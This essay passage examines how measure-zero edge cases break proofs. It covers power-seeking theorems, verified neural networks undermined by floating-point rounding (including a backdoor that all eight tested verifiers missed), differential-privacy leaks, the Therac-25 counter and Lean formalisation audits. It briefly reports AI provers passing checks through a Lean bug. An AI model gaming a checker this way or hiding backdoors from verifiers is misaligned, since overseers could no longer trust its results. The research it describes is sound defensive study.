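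The count also depends on how we divide the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and there are still two rooms, the best state is in Dreamland in ten out of every twelve arrangements, so by the original reasoning most agents would go there. If so, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. One could object that a sensible agent would value all the Dreamland states about equally, but then the number of states is also a poor guide to whether agents would avoid shutdown.

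Thorstad adds that avoiding shutdown is a long way from disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense.

These objections don't affect the mathematics, but they weaken the theorem's use as a forecast. It would support one if design errors scrambled rewards across states more or less evenly, but it gives no evidence that they do.

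*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, drops the assumption that agents act optimally. It requires only that changing a parameter can redirect the agent's choice. In one example, a rule takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise, so five of the six settings lead to B. The result doesn't cover a rule that always chooses A, because no setting can redirect it. To apply the result to a real system, someone would still have to show that training responds to changes in the reward in the required way, and establish which settings developers are likely to use. In 2023 Turner described the original theorems as technically correct but practically irrelevant to alignment, since real policies aren't optimal and reward functions aren't goals.

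### Does alignment fail if safe policies have measure zero?

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) uses "almost all" to argue that alignment is impossible. According to Yao, the safe settings of a neural network's weights have measure zero, so training will almost surely miss them. For a network with a million weights, Yao estimates that finding a safe setting by random sampling would take about 2^1,000,000 attempts.

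The claim about measure zero is false for some very simple networks. Suppose a network with weights w and b takes an input x between 0 and 1 and outputs max(0, wx + b), and only outputs above 1 are harmful. The network is safe for every input if b ≤ 1 and w + b ≤ 1. These settings fill an infinite wedge of the (w, b) plane, which has nonzero area. Yao's proof sketch relies on the boundary between safe and unsafe settings being thin and on small changes being able to cross it, but small changes can cross it only from nearby settings. If w and b are both 0, for example, changing each by up to 0.5 leaves the network safe.

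Random sampling also produced safe policies in Yao's own experiment. Of 50,000 random linear policies, about 186 (0.372 percent, or one in 270) had a hazard probability below the chosen threshold of 0.01. A computer could find such a policy very quickly this way, although Yao presents the result as evidence of extreme rarity. The 0.01 threshold is, however, much looser than the one in a billion that Yao thinks society will demand.

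Even if the safe settings did have measure zero, training could still reach them. Yao's argument about training paths requires the safe set to have at least two fewer dimensions than the whole space, and measure zero doesn't guarantee that. For example, a line on a map has no area, but it has only one dimension fewer than the map, so a road can cross it.

Training does not follow a random path either, so it can reach a setting that a uniformly random choice would hit with probability zero. Suppose the only safe setting is w = 0 and u = 0, and training reduces the error w² + u² by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the error fastest. The slopes are 2w and 2u, so subtracting half of each slope from its weight takes the weights from any starting point to (0, 0) in one step.

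Real networks also have finite precision and therefore only finitely many settings, so the measure-zero argument doesn't apply to them directly. Yao offers a separate argument for finite sets. There are 2^(2^m) different yes-or-no functions of m bits, so if only one is safe, the safe fraction is tiny (1 in 256 for three bits). This rarity comes from assuming that there is a single safe function. If only one of the eight possible three-bit inputs can lead to harm, and one of the two answers to it is safe, then half of the functions are safe.

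These replies don't show that training will produce a safe system. How likely that is depends on which policies training tends to produce, and the volume of the safe set doesn't provide that information.

### Near misses in causal inference

Ignoring a set because it has measure zero can also be a mistake. In causal inference, researchers try to work out from data which variables affect which others. Many of their methods assume faithfulness, meaning that variables are statistically independent only when the causal structure requires it, never because two effects happen to cancel out. The usual justification is that exact cancellation has measure zero.

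Suppose X affects Y directly with strength c. X also affects Z with strength a, and Z affects Y with strength b. The total effect of X on Y is c + ab. If the three strengths are independent uniform draws between −1 and 1, the total has probability zero of being exactly zero, but about a 10 percent chance of being within 0.1 of zero. An effect that small may be hard to distinguish from none in a modest sample of noisy data.

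Researchers who want reliable results from finite data therefore often assume strong faithfulness, which requires every dependence that the causal structure allows to be stronger than some threshold. In 2013 Caroline Uhler, Garvesh Raskutti, Peter Bühlmann and Bin Yu showed that violations of this condition have positive volume and can fill a surprisingly large part of the space.

Near violations of faithfulness quickly become likely as a chain of variables gets longer. Suppose each variable in a chain of 31 affects the next with a strength drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and each step adds independent noise of variance 1. The chain violates strong faithfulness at a threshold of 0.1 if any link has an absolute strength below 0.1. All 30 links avoid this with probability 0.9^30, or about 4 percent, so at least about 96 percent of such chains violate the condition, even though exact violations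 of faithfulness have probability zero.

In a regulated system, even exact cancellation may be normal. Suppose each one-degree drop in the outdoor temperature would cool a house by half a degree, and an ideal thermostat adds enough heat to offset this. The indoor temperature then stays at 20 degrees and shows no correlation with the temperature outside. An analyst who assumed faithfulness would conclude that the weather has no effect on the house. The two effects cancel because the thermostat adjusts the heating until they do, so the probability that randomly drawn effects would cancel is irrelevant.

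The compensation payments that make an agent indifferent to shutdown produce an exact cancellation in the same way.

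## Measure-zero events on real computers

Many proofs about software assume that a program calculates with real numbers and makes decisions instantly. Real computers do neither, and systems in use have failed at points that such proofs exclude.

Most programs use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of binary digits, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers grow as the numbers get larger. In the common 32-bit format, the next number after 2^24 is 2^24 + 2. Adding 1 to 2^24 gives a result halfway between the two, and the standard tie-breaking rule picks the one whose last stored binary digit is 0, which is 2^24. So (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 comes out as 0, although (2^24 − 2^24) + 1 comes out as 1.

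### Neural networks with proofs of robustness

An image classifier scores each possible label and picks the one with the highest score. Changes too small for people to notice can alter the label, so researchers have built verifiers, programs that try to prove this can't happen near a given image. A verifier considers every image in which each pixel differs from the original by at most some amount ε. It looks for the smallest lead the original label has over its best rival on any of these images. If that lead is above zero, the label is the same on all of them.

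That proof applies to real arithmetic. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found violations of such guarantees by looking for images that passed verification with almost no margin. They trained small networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and checked them with the verifier MIPVerify.

1. They dimmed a test image until the verifier only just certified it. Removing another ten-millionth of the original brightness would have lost the certificate.
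2. They used the verifier to find a permitted image on which the correct label had almost no lead.
3. They made random changes of at most 0.0000002 to patches of that image and kept those that reduced the lead, for up to 1,000 rounds or until the label changed.

The test covered 32 images from each of two datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and five ways of running the same network, for a total of 320 cases. The attack succeeded in 82 of them, 16 for MNIST and 66 for CIFAR-10. A fast but less accurate method of running the network on a graphics card accounted for 32 of the 82 successes.

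Jia and Rinard reject the idea of verifying ε = 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because nothing keeps the error within that margin, and whoever supplies the network can make the error larger. CROWN, a more conservative verifier, certified none of the dimmed MNIST images, but Jia and Rinard could still build a network for which it gave a false guarantee.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can still be wrong about a deployed network even if it keeps track of its own rounding errors, as some already did. Such a verifier correctly bounds the result of exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its results. They hid extra neurons in a digit classifier to calculate sums like the one above. The answer depends on the machine's precision and the order in which it adds, and some answers trigger a backdoor that changes the labels. On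 the same software and graphics card, one such network labelled 98.11 percent of test images correctly when it processed ten at a time and 0.11 percent when it processed one at a time.

All eight verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested missed the backdoor that responded to precision. All eight also missed the hardest of the three that responded to the order of addition, although that backdoor went off in none of the eight environments the researchers tried. They did not offer a repaired verifier, and they expect that a repaired verifier would need strong assumptions about the machine that runs the network.

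*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) provides a guarantee of this kind for one class of networks. It builds on an existing, formally verified certifier that does its own arithmetic in exact fractions. The certifier accepts an image if the top score leads every other score by more than Lε, where L limits how fast the lead can change as the image changes. Since L is an overestimate, one might hope that the slack would absorb any rounding.

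For ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only when ε was about two millionths or less, and none for the test images at the usual values of ε. Murray then added a million to every neuron's output in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted the effect afterwards. In real arithmetic the two changes almost exactly cancel, but in floating point they make the rounding errors about a million times larger. The network still labelled 98.33 percent of test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000. For 24 of those, Murray found a permitted image that received a different label, because the certifier's proof, though correct, assumes that the network runs in real arithmetic. After similar changes, Murray refuted 204 certificates on Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 370 on CIFAR-10.

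Murray's repair requires the lead to exceed Lε plus a bound on how far rounding can move the scores for any input within ε of the image. Measurements from a 64-bit run of the network can tighten that bound. The table shows the percentage of test cases that were both certified and correctly labelled. HIGGS is a particle-physics dataset.

| Dataset | Rounding ignored | Rounding bounded | Rounding bounded, with measurements |
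|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| HIGGS | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

These figures are for networks running in 32-bit arithmetic. The repair has no downside at 64 bits, but at 16 bits it can't certify anything. Each check takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is an unverified Python program. The guarantee covers fully connected networks whose activation functions involve no rounding, on machines that follow the floating-point standard.

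### Derivatives that are wrong "almost nowhere"

Training a network requires computing how its error changes with each weight. Software does this by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to every operation in the program. The computed slope can be wrong where a function has a kink. The popular function ReLU(x) is the larger of x and 0, so its slope is 0 for negative x, 1 for positive x, and undefined at x = 0, where the main software libraries use 0. ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) always equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but these libraries give 0 at x = 0.

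Mathematicians had proved that, for a large class of programs, automatic differentiation gives wrong derivatives only on a set of measure zero. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, pointed out that this does not guarantee correct results on a computer, because the finitely many numbers it can store also form a set of measure zero. The software could be wrong at all of them.

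Lee and colleagues gave a program for which this happens. If a machine could store only 0 and 1, one version would be

½[ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)] + ½[ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x)].

This equals x − ½, so its slope is 1. The software treats the first bracket's slope as 0 at x = 0 and the second bracket's slope as 0 at x = 1, so it returns a slope of ½ at both of the machine's numbers.

The general program contains an adjustable constant λ. Lee and colleagues write that the software returns λ, which is wrong unless λ = 1. With n machine numbers, it actually returns λ + 1 − 1/n, which is wrong unless λ = 1/n. This slip is harmless because λ can still be set to produce any wrong answer.

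The paper proves that if every neuron has its own bias (an adjustable constant added to its input), automatic differentiation gives the right answer wherever a derivative exists. The share of weight settings where none exists is at most the number of kinks divided by the number of machine numbers. For a network with a million ReLUs, this bound is about 0.02 percent with 32-bit weights. With 16-bit weights it is above 100 percent, so it is uninformative. The theorems also assume that the software makes no rounding errors when calculating the derivative.

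An earlier experiment shows how much that last assumption matters. In *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) trained two copies of a digit classifier from the same starting weights on the same data, changing only the slope of ReLU at zero, which was 0 in one copy and 1 in the other. In theory, with a random start and a random step size, the two runs are identical with probability one. In 32-bit arithmetic, they were identical until step 65, when the input to one ReLU was exactly zero and the runs diverged. In 64-bit arithmetic, they stayed identical.

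Bertoin and colleagues also drew 1,000 random weight settings and tested whether the choice of slope changed the computed derivative for any batch of training data.

| Precision | Weight settings affected | Batches affected |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 100% | 0.05% |
| 32 bits | 40% | 0.0002% |
| 64 bits | 0% | 0% |

Each batch is very unlikely to be affected, but training uses many batches. On CIFAR-10, moving the slope at zero more than 0.1 away from the usual 0 made one network less accurate. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales values inside the network, removed the effect in that network. The usual choice of 0 seemed to work best, so this edge case probably does little damage in ordinary training.

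Rounding can cause other mismatches between a program's outputs and its computed derivatives. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (2024) describes a program that is mathematically always zero but sometimes has a non-zero computed derivative. Park, Park and Hwang (2026) proved in *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* that a network can combine almost any outputs with almost any computed derivatives, including derivatives that are zero everywhere. Testers often follow derivatives to find inputs that fool a network. If the derivatives are all zero, they give testers no direction, so a failed search is weak evidence of safety. The theorem shows only that such networks exist, and ordinary training may never produce one.

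### Gaps in privacy-protecting noise

Differential privacy protects people in a database by adding random noise to the answers it gives. Suppose databases D and D′ differ in one person's data. For every set S of possible answers, the definition requires

P(answer from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(answer from D′ is in S),

where a smaller ε means more privacy. Any answer that is possible with D must therefore also be possible with D′. For a count, which one person can change by at most 1, the textbook method adds noise from a Laplace distribution, a two-sided bell with a sharp peak, whose spread λ is 1/ε.

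Programs usually generate this noise by drawing a random number U between 0 and 1 and calculating λ ln U with a random sign. With real numbers, this can produce any amount of noise, but in floating point it produces some numbers for several values of U and never produces others. Adding the true count shifts these gaps, so which answers are impossible depends on the count.

Mironov's *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* (2012) gives an example with λ = 3 and a true count of either 0 or 1. The answer 1.5 + 2 × 2^−52 can occur only if the count is 1, and 1.5 + 3 × 2^−52 only if it is 0. Anyone who sees one of these answers knows the count, which violates differential privacy for every ε.

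Adding more noise doesn't solve the problem. With λ = 1,000,000, ε should in theory be one millionth, but a single answer still ruled out one of two neighbouring databases almost 40 percent of the time. All four general-purpose systems that Mironov examined were vulnerable. On one of them, Mironov reconstructed a database of 18,000 records with fewer than 1,000 queries, while the total ε the system calculated stayed below one millionth.

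Two simple repairs fail. If a program rounds the noise to multiples of 2^−32 and then adds it, two true answers that differ by 2^−33 have no possible outputs in common. Filling the gaps in the noise also fails, because the addition rounds again in a way that depends on the true answer.

Mironov's solution, the snapping mechanism, limits the true answer to a range from −B to B, adds carefully drawn noise, and rounds the sum to the nearest multiple of the smallest power of two that is at least λ, with ties rounded up. It then limits the result to the same range, so the possible outputs are the same for every database. The rounding adds an error smaller than λ, and the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + 2^−49Bε.

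Ties can also make the noise too small. Mironov considers a list with 2^30 as its first entry, followed by 2^30 entries of −2^−23, which a program adds from left to right in 64-bit arithmetic. The program gets the correct total, 2^30 − 128. If one person raises the first entry by 1, every subtraction lands exactly halfway between two machine numbers. The tie-breaking rule restores the previous value each time, so the total stays at 2^30 + 1. Raising one entry by 1 has therefore raised the total by 129, but the program's noise is scaled to hide a change of 1.

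Attacks and repairs continued after 2012. *Are We There Yet?* (Jin, McMurtry and colleagues, 2021) extended the attack to Gaussian (bell-curve) noise and to deep learning models trained with differential privacy. *Precision-based attacks and interval refining* (2022) describes new attacks on existing libraries and a general repair that gives the same result as drawing an exact real number and then rounding it. Desfontaines (2023) listed the OpenDP library as repaired and IBM's as fixed only for Laplace noise.

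Susag and Hsu (2026), in *Verifying ε-Differential Privacy Bit by Bit*, calculated every output's probability exactly instead of sampling. To keep this manageable, they used 16-bit arithmetic and compared only the true answers 0 and 1. Their tool found violations in all three versions of the textbook method that they tried, and it verified the snapping mechanism in all nine settings. The snapping mechanism redraws a random number whenever it gets zero, so it could in principle redraw forever, which is a measure-zero event. They handled this by distributing the probability of zero among the other outcomes.

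As printed, the theorem adapted from Mironov mistakenly requires B to be greater than ε, which is false for two of the three choices of B and ε. Mironov's original condition, that B is greater than 1/ε, holds for all three.

### Circuits that cannot decide in time

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport wrote a paper in 1984 on what he called Buridan's principle: no device can be guaranteed to make a discrete decision within a bounded time if its input has a continuous range of values. The name comes from the story of a donkey that starves halfway between two equal bales of hay.

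Suppose the bales are at positions 0 and 1, and the donkey has one hour to reach either. If it starts at a bale, it is still there after an hour. If its final position depends continuously on its starting position, some starting point must leave it strictly between the bales when the hour is up. The same argument works for any time limit. A rule such as "go left if the distances are equal" doesn't help, because the donkey must first decide whether they are equal, which is another discrete decision about a continuous quantity.

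This problem arises when computers read signals from outside. At each tick of the computer's clock, a circuit called a synchroniser registers a signal as 0 or 1. If the signal changes just as the clock ticks, the circuit's output can hang between the two values, and different parts of the computer may then read it differently.

Lamport later recalled that designers had understood this in the 1950s, forgotten it, and rediscovered it in the early 1970s. Even then, people were hard to convince because they thought a circuit with only two stable states must always be in one of them. In 1973 Thomas Chaney and Charles Molnar published measurements of circuits that hung between the two states. Lamport thought some computers had probably been failing once or twice a week before designers recognised the cause. When he submitted his paper to *Science*, one reviewer suggested it might be an elaborate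 joke, and the journal rejected it.

A signal that leaves the circuit perfectly balanced may have probability zero, but with any fixed deadline, signals close to that point cause failures too. Engineers make such failures rare by waiting longer before they use the result, though no finite wait eliminates them. Suppose a circuit starts to hang 10,000 times a second, and each nanosecond of waiting leaves a tenth as many cases undecided. After 9 nanoseconds the computer would fail about once a day, and after 13 about once in 32 years.

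### The Therac-25 counter

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses to at least six patients between 1985 and 1987. In a detailed investigation published in 1993, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner report that the last of these accidents, in Yakima, Washington, involved a counter that could hold only the values 0 to 255.

A radiation therapy machine used a turntable to move different equipment into the beam's path. Its software checked the turntable's position only when a counter was not zero. While an operator set up a treatment, a routine ran hundreds of times and added 1 to the counter on each pass, on the assumption that this would keep it above zero. But on every 256th pass the counter wrapped around to zero and the software skipped the check.

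In Yakima, the operator pressed the "set" button just as the counter reached zero, while the turntable was still in the position for lining up the patient with a light. The machine fired its beam with nothing in place to spread it, and the patient died about three months later from complications of the overdose. If an operator presses the button at a random moment with the turntable in the wrong place, the chance of this failure is roughly 1 in 256. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, repaired the fault by setting the counter to a fixed non-zero value instead of adding 1 to it.

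The manufacturer's 1983 safety analysis could not have found the fault because it left out any remaining programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It attributed computer errors to faulty hardware or random electrical disturbances, so it would have covered a stray particle resetting the counter to zero but not a program doing so on every 256th pass. The analysis nevertheless gave a probability of 10^−11 that the computer would select the wrong energy, a number for which Leveson and Turner found no justification. The earlier Therac-20 had independent hardware protection against such errors, but the Therac-25 relied much more on its software.

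## What proof assistants find in published arguments, and what they miss

If the Therac-25's counter is modeled as an eight-bit number, a proof assistant such as Lean won't accept a proof that it stays above zero, because 255 + 1 wraps around to 0. If the counter were modeled as a natural number, Lean would accept a one-line proof, because adding 1 to a natural number never gives zero. The actual machine would still have the dangerous overflow.

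A proof assistant exposes the edge cases that a formal statement covers. People still have to decide whether the statement covers the right ones.

### How an edge case becomes an open goal

A proof assistant such as Lean keeps a list of goals, which are the statements the user still has to prove. When the user splits an argument into cases, each case becomes a separate goal, and the proof is complete only when the list is empty. An awkward case that a writer might forget in prose, or pass over with "clearly" or "similarly", therefore stays on the list until the user proves it.

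A user who formalises Vickrey's theorem on second-price auctions and defines the winner as "the highest bidder" has to prove that there is exactly one. They can't do this when the highest bids tie, so they have to add a tie-breaking rule or change the definition. Lange and colleagues formalised the theorem in 2013 to compare the systems Isabelle, Mizar, Theorema and Hets. Manfred Kerber, Christoph Lange and Colin Rowat used it again in 2016, in *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning*, to show economists how such a proof works.

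Let v be what the item is worth to Alice and m the highest of the other bids. To show that bidding v is at least as good as any other bid, the user compares what Alice earns in four cases.

| Bidding v | Bidding something else | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Alice wins | Alice wins | v − m ≥ v − m |
| Alice wins | Alice loses | v − m ≥ 0 |
| Alice loses | Alice wins | 0 ≥ v − m |
| Alice loses | Alice loses | 0 ≥ 0 |

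The second goal needs v ≥ m, which holds if Alice won with a bid of v. The third needs v ≤ m, which holds if she lost with it. At a tie, v equals m and both goals hold, whoever gets the item.

Now suppose the user defines a winner as someone who bids strictly more than everyone else. The user can still prove all four goals, so Lean accepts the theorem that honest bidding is best. But under this definition, nobody gets the item when the top bids tie. The user would discover this only when trying to prove another part of Vickrey's result, that the item goes to someone who values it most.

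### Errors in published proofs

One of the earliest audits of this kind concerned an algorithm for flight-control computers, which have to keep their clocks close together even if some clocks are faulty. Leslie Lamport and Michael Melliar-Smith had published the algorithm with an unusually careful proof. John Rushby and Friedrich von Henke checked the proof in a system called EHDM and reported the results between 1989 and 1993. They found flaws in the main induction and in four of the five supporting lemmas, although the algorithm itself works. Many of the flaws came from steps that treated small quantities as negligible. Rushby and von Henke replaced the approximations with exact bounds, and the resulting proof was simpler.

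In 2021, Joseph Tassarotti and colleagues found a gap in a textbook argument while formalising one of the simplest results in learning theory. A learner sees random numbers, each labelled positive if it is at most an unknown threshold t. It guesses that t is the largest number it has seen labelled positive, so it makes mistakes only on numbers between its guess and t. The theorem bounds the chance that its error rate exceeds some ε.

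The usual proof uses a point θ chosen so that a random number falls between θ and t with probability exactly ε. If at least one example falls in that interval, the learner's guess is at least θ and its error rate is at most ε. The probability that all n examples fall outside it is (1 − ε)^n, which is about 0.5 percent for ε = 0.1 and n = 50.

But θ may not exist. Suppose every number is either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and t is 1. Any interval that ends at 1 and includes it has probability 1/2 or 1, never 0.1. The proof relies on the unstated assumption that the distribution has no point masses (single values with positive probability), but the theorem is supposed to hold for every distribution.

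The argument works if θ is instead the largest point for which the interval from θ to t, including both ends, has probability at least ε. Without θ, the interval has probability at most ε. The error rate can exceed ε only if every example misses the larger interval, because a single example there limits the error rate to the probability of the smaller one. In the example, θ is 1, the larger interval has probability 1/2 and the smaller one is empty. If all the positive numbers together have probability below ε, there is no such θ, but the error rate is then below ε anyway.

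Terence Tao found a slip in one of his new papers in October 2023 while formalising it in Lean. One step used the expression ½ log((n − 1)/(n − k − 1)), which divides by zero when n is 3 and k is 2. He noticed it because Lean required a proof that n − 3 was positive, and he had assumed only that n was greater than 2. The argument still worked for larger n, and Tao handled the small cases with cruder methods.

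In these examples the main result survived, but *Machine-checked refutation of a convergence theorem in dopamine-dependent credit assignment with Kairos* reports a case where the commonly repeated version of a theorem is false. The theorem concerns actor-critic learning, in which one part of a system chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. It guarantees that the process settles down, but people often leave out the assumption that certain quantities stay bounded, and without that assumption the process can diverge. A team using an AI system called Kairos proved 12 theorems for the corrected version completely in Lean, proved two more from stated axioms, and formalised three counterexamples to the version people repeat. The original theorem may have been correct, but an engineer who used the repeated version would have relied on a false claim.

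We can't infer from these examples how common such errors are, because people are more likely to report an audit if it finds something. Tao's slip is known mainly because he announced it.

### Formal Papers

A much larger audit, Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, appeared in December 2026. It is a collection of mathematics and computer science papers that AI models have translated into Lean, including definitions, theorems and proofs. According to the records, Gemini 4 was one of the models.

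Published counts of the collection differ. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026) gives 27,939 papers, a count obtained by an outside group, Vibe Math Lab, on 5 December. A Czech news item by miho, *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku*, gives 25,031, with 90 percent dating from 2021 to 2026. The project has repositories for work from before 1500 onwards, but the oldest are still empty.

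*倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that 1,109 records have an entry for "refuted key results". This is about 4 percent of the collection, whichever count of its size is used. According to 新智元, when Gemini couldn't prove a statement in the form it had written, it sometimes looked for a counterexample instead and had Lean check it. About another 75 percent of the papers have remarks about differences in wording and other smaller reservations, according to miho.

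One refutation concerned a paper on Bayesian learning, in which a system updates probabilities as data arrive. Several of the paper's theorems assumed that the loss function reaches a minimum, but Gemini gave a loss that falls towards zero as x grows without reaching it, as e^(−x) does. The rule about the least monitoring that keeps risk below 1 percent fails in the same kind of boundary case. Gemini added the missing condition and proved the corrected theorems, and the project's notes treat the gap as repairable.

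miho describes two cases that look more serious.

- A 2025 paper in the *Journal of Modern Dynamics* has a claim that certain averages approach 1. The AI's report gives a case in which their real part stays at one half. It offers a different method of approximation as a repair, but also lists other problems for which it found none.
- A paper at the 2026 ICALP conference adds a rule to a system for writing proofs and concludes that the larger system is more powerful. The report objects that the new rule already follows from the old ones. It disputes three claims and offers no repair.

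Google DeepMind warns that a mismatch is not necessarily an error in the paper. The AI may have mistranslated the claim, missed a condition stated elsewhere, or worked from an old version. The author may have followed a convention that every reader in the field knows. The metadata that 新智元 examined marked papers as reviewed by an AI agent and their original authors as not yet contacted.

Many papers rely on well-known theorems that nobody has yet put into Lean. The project enters these "megatheorems" as axioms, so any result that uses one is conditional on it. If the AI misstates a megatheorem and makes it false, Lean can derive anything from it, including a refutation of a true theorem. The project records which axioms each paper depends on, so a reader can check them.

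I would therefore treat the 1,109 as places worth checking. The log of *Formal Conjectures* is a reason for caution, since only one of its 291 faulty statements came from a mathematical error in the source. A counterexample that Lean has checked is better evidence than a failed proof attempt, but it refutes only the formal statement, so somebody still has to compare that statement with the paper.

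### When the formal statement is wrong

The edge cases that break prose arguments also break formal statements. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A Lean version stated for all natural numbers a, b and c looks right and compiles, but it is false and so can't be proved, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

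A mistake of that kind is fairly safe, because the attempt to prove the statement fails. The dangerous mistakes make a statement easier.

Every function in Lean has to return a value for every input, so Lean's library defines division by zero to give zero. It also defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers and the square root of −1 as 0 for real numbers. These conventions are consistent, but they change what a formula means. "Some number x satisfies 1/x = 0" is false in ordinary mathematics but true in Lean, because x = 0 works.

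If the alarm never sounds, the ratio formula for the probability of harm given an alarm is 0/0, which Lean evaluates as zero. A safety engineer could therefore prove that "given an alarm, the probability of harm is at most 1 percent" even if the alarm is disconnected. The probability of *no* harm given an alarm would also be zero, so a useful check is to prove that the two probabilities add up to 1. That proof requires the assumption the engineer left out, that the alarm has a positive probability of sounding.

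In 2025, Aristotle, an AI system built by the company Harmonic, found a short proof of a Lean version of Problem 124 from a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem asks whether sums of powers of given bases can produce every sufficiently large number. The Lean version is easier because it allows the zeroth power of each base, which is 1, while the other version excludes it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) notes that nobody had spotted the difference until the AI found a trivial proof.

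A formal statement can also be vacuous. One problem in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, involved a repeating sequence with smallest period N. The Lean version required that no number below N be a period. But every sequence has period 0, since shifting it by 0 places leaves it unchanged. The hypotheses contradicted one another, so a prover could derive any conclusion from them. Beer and colleagues found similar vacuous passes in chip verification. In Lean, a simple defence is to prove that at least one example satisfies all the hypotheses.

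Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such defects in five widely used benchmarks, collections of Lean problems for testing AI provers. They wrote programs that flag risky patterns, such as a division with no proof that the divisor isn't zero, and ran them on 13 versions of the benchmarks, containing 10,318 statements. The programs raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of which came with a certificate that a computer could check, such as a counterexample or a proof that the hypotheses conflict. The table gives the figures for some of the versions.

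| Benchmark | Statements | Warnings | Certified faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| miniF2F, version 2c | 488 | 193 | 8 |
| ProofNet | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProofNet#, a corrected version | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

These figures aren't error rates, because several of the 13 versions are copies of one another, a statement can trigger more than one warning, and many warnings are false alarms. ProverBench looks much worse than the others because 199 of its certified faults involve axioms. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a prover could "solve" a problem stated as an axiom by citing that axiom. Without those faults, ProverBench has nine certified faults, or just under 3 percent of its statements, which is close to the rate for FormalMath. Division by zero was the most common warning, with 1,518 cases.

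The certified faults also include only those a program can confirm. A missing hypothesis that makes a theorem easier often leaves it true, so no counterexample exists. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 detected 91 percent of such mismatches between prose and Lean, but only about a quarter of the mismatches it flagged were real.

Faults can raise or lower a benchmark's scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements that had certified faults. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals. After the corrections, one solved three and the other solved two. In ProofNet, the faults had made problems easier, so repairs lowered the scores.

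### Buzzard's tests for AI-written Lean code

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard argues that a reader who sees "checked in Lean" should run some tests before taking the paper's theorem as proved. He has no reason to think the OpenAI papers would fail these tests, but nobody had yet checked many of them.

The most important test is whether the Lean statement matches the theorem in the paper. For about 38 of the 290 papers, the Lean code doesn't state the main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, an impressive but different result.

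Someone who knows Lean can usually compare statements easily, but some comparisons take a lot of reading. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry. The file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the list.

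Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence that no definition accidentally left a group off the list, because the theorem would then be false, as Fermat's Last Theorem is when zero is allowed. But if a definition accidentally added groups to the list, the theorem would still be true, though somewhat weaker, and a successful proof wouldn't reveal the mistake.

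The code also has to compile on a machine the reader trusts. When Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Buzzard to look at the resulting 13 million lines of code. He declined to comment until he had seen the proof compile. His own computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He recommends running such code in a sandbox, because a Lean file can execute other programs and could in theory delete the reader's files.

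A reader should also check which axioms a proof uses, which Lean has a command to list. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the tool comparator, which allows only a conservative set of axioms and forbids some shortcuts. One of these shortcuts relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, the small program that checks each step, and people have used compiler bugs to "prove" false statements.

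AI provers have found holes in proof assistants. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a search command called apply? could report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. A system that is rewarded whenever its proof passes is also rewarded for finding edge cases in the checker.

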